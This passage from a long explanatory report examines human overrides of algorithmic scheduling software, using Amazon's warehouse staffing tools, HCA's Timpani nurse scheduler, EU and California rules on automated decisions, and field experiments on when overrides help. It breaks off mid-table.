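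### Amazon's managers and the case for enforcement

In 2026 Amazon was testing software that recommends where warehouse managers should put their staff. Most of the public information about it comes from internal documents and chat messages that Business Insider obtained and other outlets summarised. *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that one tool, Full Facility Load Balancing, rechecks staffing roughly every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed spots to busier ones. That makes about 160 checks in an eight-hour shift. Not every check leads to a proposed move, but a manager who spent one minute on each check would use a third of the shift.

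The fullest summary, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), names two related tools. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station records when support staff check in. All of these tools began as aids to managers. Some managers ignored the recommendations, asked engineers to switch the automation off, or found ways around it.

Some managers who overrode the software told colleagues that they needed more people than it allowed, or that they wanted to keep workers in their own area to maintain that area's output. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers also complained that the software pulled people away from areas that urgently needed them and didn't account for individual workers' strengths. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software*, adds that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns.

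Some overrides draw on facts that the software lacks, while others protect one manager's area at the expense of the rest. An outsider may not be able to tell which is which. Suppose the software divides 30 workers among three areas, assigning them 12, 10 and 8. The first manager keeps 14, saying that a late truck is coming, which leaves the other two areas two workers short between them. This may be the best arrangement for the whole warehouse if the truck is coming, but if the manager just likes to have spare workers, the other areas are short-staffed for that manager's benefit.

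If the software doesn't store a manager's refusal as a pin, it may propose the same move again three minutes later. The manager then has good reason to ask for the software to be switched off, even if most of its advice is sound. The reporting doesn't show whether Amazon's tool stores refusals.

Amazon's planners, by contrast, wrote in an internal document quoted by IT之家 that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model unless the system enforced its decisions. According to another document, nobody could truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. The company began to track manual changes more closely, and planning documents made enforcement the goal for 2026.

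The first argument is right about coordination. A plan that moves two people from one area to another fails if the first manager won't release them, and the second manager then has reason to distrust the next plan. This is a reason to make it hard for one manager to take workers from another without agreement, but not a reason to enforce a move that both managers think is a mistake.

The need to measure how well recommendations work is a reason to enforce them on some shifts, but not on all shifts permanently. Amazon needs some shifts in which people follow the recommendations. It could enforce them on randomly chosen shifts for a few weeks, with an emergency stop, and compare those shifts with the others. If it enforced them permanently everywhere, it would know how the warehouse performs under the software but would have no shifts left to compare with, so it wouldn't know how the warehouse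 would have performed under its managers.

Enforcement could even make the data worse. According to the documents, some warehouses had more staff than planned, and people edited time records by hand to hide hours. Hidden overrides do more damage than open ones because the software then plans from false records, and managers who can no longer override openly may hide more of their changes. Amazon would do better to let managers override the software openly in ten seconds, with a reason, and to follow up when one manager's reasons are repeatedly wrong.

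Amazon disputes much of this account. A spokesperson called the story's central premise incorrect and said that managers still make the final staffing decisions, while the software gives them better information. The company says the project is a test at a small number of US warehouses. It also says that some of the quotations come from an early planning document that doesn't reflect how the system works now, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. Amazon's statements and the documents can both be accurate if managers decide during the pilot and enforcement is planned for later, but not if both describe the finished system.

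Drecksler reports that the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon also disputes these figures, saying they are inaccurate and come from hypothetical models rather than real productivity. They work out at about $28 per hour saved, which suggests that the dollar figure is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly cost of labour. If so, the projection leaves out the cost of moves that go wrong, which the managers were complaining about.

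Almost all of this concerns managers and the company. No override is reported for the workers whom the software moves, even though they may have to change stations several times in a shift.

### Timpani and the office in Nashville

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, developed its nurse-scheduling software, Timpani, with the data company Palantir. Timpani generates a schedule from nurses' roles, skills and preferences and forecasts of patient numbers. A manager then reviews the schedule, an HCA director said at a Palantir event early in the rollout, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. HCA launched Timpani at nine sites in 2023 and says more than 130 hospitals now use it.

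The claims about Timpani's benefits come from HCA. According to the same presentation, making schedules took 10 to 20 hours a month before Timpani and takes one hour with it. HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) reports that the software met 98% of nurses' requests for days off. It also quotes a director at a Tennessee hospital who told staff worried about machine errors that she would review the schedules herself.

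Stimpfel gives three 12-hour shifts a week as typical for a full-time hospital nurse, so a unit with 40 such nurses has 480 shifts to fill in four weeks. Even if the manager spends a full hour on review, that leaves seven and a half seconds per shift. This may be enough if the screen highlights the doubtful cases, but it isn't enough to look up why a nurse asked for a particular day off.

The 98% figure can also be true even if many nurses feel ignored. A nurse who asks for two days off each month makes 24 requests a year. If each request independently has a 98% chance of being granted, the chance of at least one refusal during the year is about 38%. After a refusal, the outcome depends on whether the nurse can find someone with the authority to change the schedule.

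Nurses in the union National Nurses United say they often can't override automated scheduling. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, opens with a fictional nurse called Susan, whose day it presents as a composite of real nurses' experiences. All week, Susan couldn't find anyone able to override the scheduling system, so she works a shift she had asked to have off. Because the scene is a composite, it illustrates a type of complaint and can't be verified as a specific incident.

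Nurses told the researchers that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored leave requests and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff, according to *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (格隆汇, 2026), a Chinese news brief on the report. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also reports complaints about ignored preferences and staffing at several locations.

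Six 12-hour shifts in a row would total 72 hours, twice the usual working week. A single hard constraint on consecutive shifts would prevent this, so if the complaint is accurate, the rule was missing, it was too loose, or someone relaxed it. These causes need different remedies, and the nurse who gets the roster cannot tell which one occurred.

The research drew on eight focus-group sessions with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all of them union members. The researchers accept that a sample this small can't show how common the experiences are. HCA objects that nobody can judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members, and says the software has saved nursing managers a great deal of time. The objection is fair with regard to frequency. But HCA published no method for its own figures, and time saved for managers doesn't show whether nurses can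 get a mistake corrected.

The most important claim for human control comes from National Nurses United, which said in *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, a press release for protests in August 2026, that Timpani takes staffing decisions away from hospitals' local managers and gives them to "an anonymous office in Nashville", the city where HCA has its headquarters. 828newsNOW, a local news site in Asheville, North Carolina, reported the union's position on the software but noted that it had not verified it.

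In Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026), a Mission Hospital spokesperson responded for HCA. She said that the union describes Timpani inaccurately, that HCA nurses helped create it, and that it is a resource for nurses and nurse leaders which "does not independently make scheduling decisions". Taken literally, the quoted statement doesn't contradict the union. If an employee in Nashville edits and approves the schedule, a person has made the decision, but that person isn't the ward's own manager. HCA could show who makes the decisions by publishing how many edits local managers make, how many a central team makes, and how often one reverses the other.

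The hospital and the union in Asheville also disagree about which program the hospital uses. A nurse at Mission criticised Timpani for recommending "a skeleton crew" and overlooking specialised training, but the hospital says it doesn't use Timpani. It says it uses HCA Inspire, which its spokesperson called a separate application. The union treats the two as one product. The nurse said that the name Timpani appears in Inspire's updates and error messages, and HCA's own magazine says that Timpani's mobile version is on the Inspire app. If staff can't tell which program produced their schedule, they will struggle to find out who can change it.

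The dispute continues. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reported that nurses planned to demonstrate in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir.

### Answering for a schedule that someone else controls

An organisation can take control of a schedule away from someone and still blame them for the results. If Amazon enforces staffing numbers but still judges each manager on the output of one area, the manager answers for a result that the software largely determines. A charge nurse on a short-staffed ward has the same problem with higher stakes, because patients still need care, whoever wrote the roster. Wells and Park say hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

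Conversely, a central team can have control with little accountability. It may edit hundreds of rosters without ever meeting the people who work them, and if a ward is short of staff on Saturday night, the local manager takes the phone calls. The central team then gets no feedback that might improve the next roster.

A practical check is to ask, for each outcome someone has to answer for, which decisions affecting it they could have changed in time. At the clinic, the planner may have to explain why Ben was idle at 11. If only the manager can edit the setting that determined the cost of an idle hour, the manager should explain it. If the planner could have moved a patient but had only two minutes to check the whole day, the clinic should treat that as a staffing decision, not the planner's mistake.

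To make this possible, the record for each published schedule needs the solver's proposal, every human change with a name and a reason, and any change that somebody requested but lacked the authority to make. Refused requests matter most, because a log of only successful overrides would contain nothing for Susan's week.

### When the EU AI Act covers a roster

Employers can choose many of these arrangements, but some laws require an override or make one worth having. None of the main laws was written specifically for rosters.

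| Rules | When they cover scheduling | What they require of an override | Whom they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system affects terms of work or allocates tasks by personal traits | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Workers themselves, and people scheduled by simpler software |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects | A person can intervene, and the worker can contest the decision | People whose manager really decides, or whose change is minor |
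| EU Platform Work Directive | A platform's software takes or supports decisions about work | Overseers have authority to override and protection for using it | Staff of ordinary hospitals, shops and warehouses |
| California's privacy regulations | Software replaces human judgement in allocating work | Mainly notice and an explanation, with no general right to an override | Workers at small firms, non-profits and public bodies |

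The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main duties to systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI that makes decisions affecting existing workers' terms of work, promotion or dismissal, AI that monitors and evaluates them, and AI that allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits.

The list doesn't name scheduling, so whether scheduling software is high-risk depends largely on how it works. A program that sends the fastest packer to the busiest station allocates tasks by personal traits, while one that sends whoever is free, using only parcel volumes, probably doesn't. Amazon's managers complained that the software ignored individual strengths, and fixing that in a European warehouse would move it towards the high-risk category. A system that sets people's hours, and with them their pay, could also fall into the category because it arguably affects the terms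 of their work.

The software must also count as AI. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some programs that only speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation. The clinic's solver, with its handwritten rules, might well not count, while a system that forecasts demand by machine learning and rosters people accordingly is much more likely to. The distinction is odd from the worker's point of view, because a bad shift is equally bad whichever method produced it. A provider can also argue that a listed system does only narrow or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but that exception isn't available if the system profiles people.

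For a system that qualifies, Article 14 comes close to specifying an override. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. The design must also let them decide not to use the system in a particular situation, disregard, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

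Those two articles would rule out a high-risk scheduler that nobody at the employer can override, but they would allow a central team to hold that power. The employer may choose a trained and authorised person in another city and give the ward manager no editing rights. The Act also gives the scheduled worker no power to override the system, though in some cases of serious harm to the worker's interests, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

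The 2024 text applied these duties to employment systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An employer should therefore take the date from the current consolidated text rather than from older guides.

### Fully automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

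Moving one appointment from 10 to 11 is unlikely to be significant enough, but a decision about access to work may be. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored riders and gave those with higher scores earlier access to the best slots. The authority found, among other things, that the company had not secured riders' right to human intervention.

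A roster that a manager approves may still count as a decision based "solely" on software. European data protection authorities say that the person must have real influence on the result, including the authority and competence to change it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided in the SCHUFA case that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew heavily on it. By the same reasoning, seven and a half seconds per shift could be a weak defence for a European employer.

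The other weakness is that the answer can come too late. The GDPR gives an organisation up to a month to respond to a request under Article 22, and longer in complicated cases. If the clinic publishes its roster a week ahead, Ben could work the disputed shift and receive the answer three weeks later. For the right to be useful in rostering, the employer has to answer before the commitment point, though the regulation doesn't require this.

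### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, applies most directly to scheduling. It covers automated systems that take or support decisions about access to work assignments, earnings and working time. Because it includes systems that only support decisions, a platform can't avoid the rules by having someone click "approve". The directive protects self-employed people as well as employees.

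The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing this work. Such protection would have helped the planner at the start of this section, whose manager counted every change, but the AI Act doesn't provide it. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives.

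A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Ordinary shift allocation can stay automatic. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision and then request a review, and the platform must respond to that request within two weeks. This is about half the month allowed under the GDPR, but still too long to resolve a dispute about the next day's shift.

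Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Because the deadline binds governments, workers in a country that has missed it generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The directive covers only digital labour platforms, which organise work that customers request online. A nurse or a warehouse worker with an ordinary employer isn't covered, even if their software is just as automatic.

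### Does California's law reach scheduling?

California's "robo bosses" bills would regulate employers directly. Governor Newsom vetoed one of them, SB 7, in October 2025, and a successor followed in 2026. The bills would require a human decision mainly for discipline and dismissal, so they would do little for a worker who only wants a different shift.

The state's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology do apply to scheduling. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Such decisions include allocating or assigning work to employees, which should cover giving someone a shift.

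The regulations apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This probably defines a real override better than most employers' own policies do. It would also give a company such as Amazon a reason not to enforce its staffing software's recommendations in California, since software that falls outside the regulations while managers truly decide may become subject to them once it enforces its moves.

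A covered business must notify workers beforehand and explain, on request, how it used the technology. It must generally also let people opt out, except where the software only allocates work or sets pay, works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A Californian worker may therefore be entitled to know how the software assigned them a night shift but not to have anyone reconsider it.

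Union contracts may do more for HCA's nurses than any of these laws. In 2024 nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified three-year contracts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses push back on healthcare tech* reports that the contracts included safeguards on AI and gave nurses a say in how hospitals introduce new technology. Even if all 17 hospitals use Timpani, they are at most about one in eight of the hospitals using it. A say in how hospitals introduce software also does not by itself give nurses a right to change the rosters it produces. The next contracts could name the person on each shift who may change the roster, set a deadline for answering a nurse who objects, and bar the hospital from disciplining that person for making a change or the nurse for objecting.

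## Whether overrides improve the result

A union contract can name the person who may change a roster, but the change may still make the roster worse. How often that person has to be right depends on what a good change gains and what a bad one costs. Suppose a correct override gains G minutes, a wrong one loses L minutes, and a share q of overrides are correct. The average override is then worth

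q × G − (1 − q) × L,

which is positive when q is greater than L / (G + L).

Suppose a correct override saves the clinic 40 minutes and a wrong one wastes 30. Overrides then save time overall if more than 30/70 of them, or about 43%, are correct. A planner who gets 45 of 100 overrides right is wrong more often than right but still saves the clinic 150 minutes.

| | Correct | Wrong | Minutes gained | Minutes lost | Net gain |
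|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 overrides | 45 | 55 | 1,800 | 1,650 | 150 |
| Those that pass a filter | 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 |

The filter in the second row blocks some overrides. It saves 1,050 minutes by blocking 35 wrong ones and wastes 200 by blocking five correct ones. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a similar filter that the online retailer Zalando has used for prices. Algorithms price most of Zalando's products and managers can override those prices, but the filter blocks price changes it predicts will do badly.

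If each override takes the planner c minutes, the break-even share rises to (L + c) / (G + L). When c is five minutes, that share is 50%, and the unfiltered planner's gain of 150 minutes becomes a loss of 350. But a planner who occasionally prevents something serious can be wrong most of the time and still break even. If a correct override saves 300 minutes and a wrong one still wastes 30, one correct override in eleven is enough, leaving aside the planner's time.

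### Why the override log misleads

The clinic could try to find q by comparing the appointments the planner changed, say 20 out of 100, with those the planner left alone.

| | Left alone (80) | Overridden (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments that went wrong | 8 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| Appointments that would have gone wrong under the solver | 8 (10%) | 10 (50%) |

The clinic can see only the first row, in which overridden appointments go wrong three times as often. The planner prevented four failures, but picked the difficult cases, half of which would have gone wrong without the overrides. This selection bias can make a helpful planner appear to be doing harm. It can also make a planner look better than they are, since someone who moves only the most reliable patients will have an excellent record without having improved anything.

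Random assignment solves this problem. The planner enters overrides as usual, and the software carries out a randomly chosen half of them and keeps the solver's choice for the rest. Since the planner wanted to change the solver's choice in both groups, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the overrides. The clinic would have to exclude overrides that it can't safely refuse, such as one for a patient who can't come at the solver's time.

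One override in a schedule often moves other people, which complicates the comparison. If the planner gives Ben's 10 o'clock slot to P5, P4 has to move, and P4's appointment may be in the comparison group. It's safer to randomise whole days or whole sites and compare their total results. People also change with experience, so a planner who sees the solver fail on Monday may override it more on Tuesday. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) deals with how to design experiments when people use the same algorithm repeatedly.

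*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students, which could help separate the effect of an adviser's judgement from that of the software. It also recommends recording what the algorithm recommended and how advisers used it.

Sometimes the organisation never learns whether an override was right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial against an algorithm's recommendation, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. The clinic has the same problem with a patient it turns away. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed ways to estimate the accuracy of bail decisions despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did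 at least as well as the algorithm, so an average over all planners could hide a few whose overrides are worth having.

Without randomisation, researchers can statistically model which decisions people choose to change. Özdemir and Tenhiälä did this in *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* to check their study of supermarket orders. Such models help, but they depend on assumptions about why people intervene that the data can't fully test.

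### Radiologists' queues and shop managers' rosters

*Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses to study how doctors override the scheduled order for reading medical scans. Each doctor had a queue in a set order but could read the scans in a different one. Doctors tended to choose scans they expected to finish quickly and to group similar ones together. Those with more experience departed from the set order more often.

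Ibanez and colleagues estimated how reordering affected reading speed by using the fact that scans reached the doctors' queues at random. This gave doctors differing opportunities to reorder, and the researchers used that random variation as an instrumental variable, which let them estimate the effect without running an experiment. A simple comparison of reading speeds would have been misleading, because a tired doctor might both reorder more and read more slowly.

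Researchers found that reordering scans made doctors less productive, and that taking the shortest scans first reduced productivity the most. If two scans take 5 and 15 minutes, reading the shorter one first gets the first result out sooner, but the doctor still needs 20 minutes for both, plus any time spent looking through the queue.

Doctors worked faster when similar scans happened to follow one another, but more slowly when they grouped the scans themselves. Repetition evidently helped, but choosing the scans took more time than repetition saved. Having the software group the scans would give doctors the benefit without the search. The loss from reordering also shrank as doctors gained experience, so a hospital might reasonably give its senior radiologists more freedom to reorder.

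The study measured productivity, so it provides little evidence about whether a patient benefited when a doctor moved an urgent scan forward. It is also not evidence that the doctors lacked good reasons. In the break-even rule, c may have been too large for changes that each saved a few seconds to be worthwhile.

Shop managers seem to do better. *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) studies managers whose software forecasts customer demand and schedules staff to match. Kwon's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), includes this joint work and describes it as showing how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding the software. This is the field evidence closest to the shift rosters that most readers will have in mind. But managers normally choose which shifts to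 change, so the finding's reliability depends on how well the analysis accounts for those choices.

Managers may be able to help because the software has to forecast individual hours. C5i's *Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, an analytics company's account of a webinar with Raman, puts the error in yearly labour forecasts below 1% but the error in hourly ones as high as 50%. Hourly errors can cancel out over longer periods. If the software expects 20 customers an hour all day, but 30 an hour come in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, the daily total is correct but the roster is wrong all day. A manager who knows about a competitor's promotion that afternoon can correct this.

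C5i also says that managers override labour schedules 66% of the time. *AI Powered Analytics*, from the scheduling software vendor Indeavor, cites Harvard research on 99 million shifts in which managers overrode 84%. The two figures may come from different data or count changes differently, and both companies have something to sell. C5i also says the research data covers over a trillion shifts, but by its own count American retail has about 14 million employees, who would need nearly 300 years to work that many shifts at 250 a year each.

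Even an accurate override rate wouldn't show whether the overrides improved the schedule. Indeavor attributes overrides to bad input data, such as absences that never reached the software. If a manager takes someone off Saturday's roster because they are on leave, the change is correct, but it is evidence that the leave records need fixing, not that the manager plans better than the solver.

Whether an override appears to help also depends on which outcome is measured. Another chapter of Kwon's thesis, written with Raman, finds that inconsistent schedules can make workers late or absent more often. A manager who changes shifts to match the expected number of customers could therefore improve the planned roster but reduce attendance. An evaluation that compares planned staff with customers would show an improvement because it leaves out attendance.

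In San Francisco, people were involved at an earlier stage. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes software that Lian and colleagues (2025) built to let the city's school district explore thousands of near-optimal sets of school start times. Officials had to balance transport costs, policy requirements and the preferences of those affected. The new schedule saved $5 million a year. The project is good evidence that people and a solver can together produce a schedule that an organisation will adopt. But the saving came from the whole project, so it doesn't show whether the officials' choice was better than the solver's top-ranked schedule.

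### Car parts and cardboard boxes

Some of the best experiments on overrides come from outside scheduling. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with an American car parts chain. To free shelf space, its software recommended that stores drop products that sold badly. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

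To address selection bias, a car parts company followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment covered more than 30,000 products over 12 months. The stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). But for products new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new.

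While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, so the chain has no sales history for forecasting demand for new parts. But the manufacturers that supply the dealers know what is selling, and the chain's buyers talk to these manufacturers regularly. For older parts, the software already had the sales records, so the buyers had less to add.

Allowing overrides only on new products could turn the overall loss of 5.77% into a gain. Suppose new products would earn a tenth of the profit under the software alone, and overrides raise that part by 23%. Overrides on the other products must then lower their profit by about 9% to produce the overall loss. Without those overrides, total profit would be about 2.3% higher than under the software alone. The one-tenth share is invented, but the company could apply the rule in advance because it only needs to know each product's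 age.

People did better in a later experiment at a car-parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let merchants change the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. Profit rose by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The changes helped most for products with high margins, little sales history or a large supplier. More accurate forecasts didn't necessarily mean more profit, since an error on a cheap part matters less than the same error on an expensive one.

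Correcting a solver's inputs and leaving its outputs alone suits scheduling well, though the two experiments don't prove that people should work this way, because they concerned different decisions. A head nurse who expects ten extra patients on Thursday could enter that number and let the solver work out the shifts. The nurse supplies information the software lacks, and the solver still handles the rest periods, skills and leave that are hard to balance by hand.

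Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied a much smaller kind of decision. In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, often by using a larger box, and packing took longer as a result.

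The researchers then redesigned the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those packages beforehand. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* reports that, for the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% with the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The saving over the whole warehouse would be smaller, because the new algorithm didn't change the instructions for most packages.

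This experiment shows that an organisation can reduce overrides without taking away anyone's authority. If the clinic's planners always refuse to give Ana four hours without a break, the solver might as well schedule the break from the start. Its plan would score slightly worse, but the clinic would be more likely to follow it. The experiment compared two algorithms, so it doesn't show what would happen if Alibaba banned overrides. Workers might have spent even longer trying to fit everything into a box that was too small.

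### Better information or old habits

The best argument for overrides is that people have information the software lacks. The buyers' success with new car parts supports this. Similarly, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at another large retailer improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little historical data or conditions were very uncertain. At the clinic, this suggests that the planner's overrides would be likely to help in a new therapist's first month, or on the morning after a storm has closed the main road.

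The same people also override for worse reasons. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on how store managers order stock, managers kept putting off orders the software recommended and rushing to order when it recommended nothing. Doing both all the time looks more like habit than a response to fresh information, which might explain either choice on a particular day.

Local targets cause another kind of mistake. The retailer's managers made forecasts worse when they responded to pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* gives pressure from store owners as an example. Some of Amazon's warehouse managers kept extra workers to protect their own area's output. An override like this may benefit the person who makes it, so the loss appears only in the combined results for the whole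 site.

People can also overreact to what they have just seen. Özdemir and Tenhiälä study managers who order less than the software recommends and then run out of stock. Part of the problem is that sales records don't include unmet demand once a shelf is empty. If a shop stocks 10 loaves and sells them all, it can't tell whether 12 or 30 people wanted one. The clinic could make the same mistake. If it offers only two slots on Friday afternoons and two patients come, a planner may decide that Fridays are quiet and cut the hours further.

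*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, a packing study by Sun and colleagues, most clearly separates good reasons for overrides from bad ones. It distinguishes information deviations, where workers know more than the algorithm and find a better solution, from complexity deviations, where they avoid an instruction because it is complicated. Both can put the same item in the same larger box, but they need different remedies. The company should correct its data if the algorithm has the wrong dimensions for an item, and simplify its instructions if they are too complicated.

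Kesavan and Kushwaha separate overrides by whether the product is new or old, which is easier to use than sorting them by motive. A company can check a product's age in a second, but would have to watch or question a worker to learn why they chose a bigger box.

Even people with good information often use it badly. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in which people predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not they had any special knowledge. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

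Suppose the clinic's software forecasts 10 patients on Friday, the planner expects 16, and the planner always splits the difference, so the clinic prepares for 13. If the planner has heard that a neighbouring clinic is closing and 16 patients come, the clinic has prepared for three too few. If the planner only had a hunch and 10 come, it has prepared for three too many. The planner should have used their own number in the first case and the software's in the second.

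Telling people which inputs the algorithm considers reduced the bias. Scheduling software could easily do this by listing the inputs beside the forecast, for example past bookings, the day of the week and school holidays. A planner who knows about the neighbouring clinic can then see that the forecast leaves it out, while one who only remembers that last Friday was busy can see that the forecast already includes it.

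### Are people and AI better together?

This bears on a larger question in AI research, whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied that question in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a preregistered meta-analysis that combines 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, in studies published between January 2020 and June 2023.

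The researchers compared each combination of people and AI with whichever did better alone. If people get 70% of cases right, the AI gets 80% and the two together get 76%, the combination counts as worse, even though it improves on people alone. On average, the combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.23 standard deviations, a statistically significant difference. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

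Combinations of people and AI did better in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content. The studies predate today's AI models by years, so the average describes earlier systems better than current ones. The finding about relative ability may be less dated. As software improves, people who have the same information have less to add, but improved software still can't account for the patient's lift to work unless somebody enters it.

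Later field experiments are more favourable, though not uniformly so. The merchants who adjusted the forecasts beat automation by 4.92%. In another experiment, described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and algorithms evaluate loan applications together. They tested four arrangements, which varied how much information people had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasoning. In all four, people and the algorithm together did better than either alone.

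The evaluators in the loan experiment improved on the algorithm's results only because they sometimes disagreed with it. Overriding the algorithm helped most when they noticed that it was inconsistent. A scheduling system could show its planner similar inconsistencies. If the solver gives a patient an hour for a treatment this week and gave 40 minutes for the same treatment last week, the planner has a specific reason to look closer.

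In a field experiment at a pharmaceutical company, Krakowski and colleagues (2025) varied working procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives to suit how different salespeople think. Salespeople did better when the arrangement suited them, but could do worse than before when the company introduced AI without this tailoring. It is therefore hard to give one answer for a whole workforce. The bail study similarly found a few judges who didn't fit the general pattern.

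Many experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, which is easier than measuring whether overrides improve the result. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* describes a randomised trial with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery delivery company Instacart, in about 160 stores. AI guidance on where to find products raised their productivity by 3.16%. This comparison can't show whether a shopper who ignores the guidance does better or worse than one who follows it.

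The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports an experiment in which human fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone. Some overrode it even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

Under the break-even rule, such an override is hard to justify. If a solver's recommendations with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, a planner who rejects them without further information will be right 5% of the time. With the clinic's figures, 100 such overrides would lose 2,650 minutes. The odds that the solver is wrong start at 1 to 19, and the planner needs odds of at least 3 to 4. That requires evidence about 14 times as likely to appear when the solver is wrong as when it is right. A patient's call to cancel would easily be enough, but a vague feeling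 that 11 o'clock looks better wouldn't.

People can also contribute without overriding anything. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined several people's diagnoses with those of AI systems were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. Nobody had to act on these diagnoses, and schedules are harder to combine than diagnoses, since the clinic can't put P4 halfway between Ben at 10 and Ana at 11. But it could combine the planner's and the software's estimates of how long each treatment will take, then give the result to the solver.

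## What planners and scheduled workers accept

Researchers use "acceptance" to describe several different measures, and each looks different for a planner and for a scheduled worker. A planner might rebuild every schedule by hand even after the clinic has shown that its solver makes better schedules than the planner does. A worker who dislikes the solver's schedule might still turn up at nine because that is his job.

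| What researchers measure | The planner | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Says the solver's schedules are usually sound | Says the solver treats him fairly |
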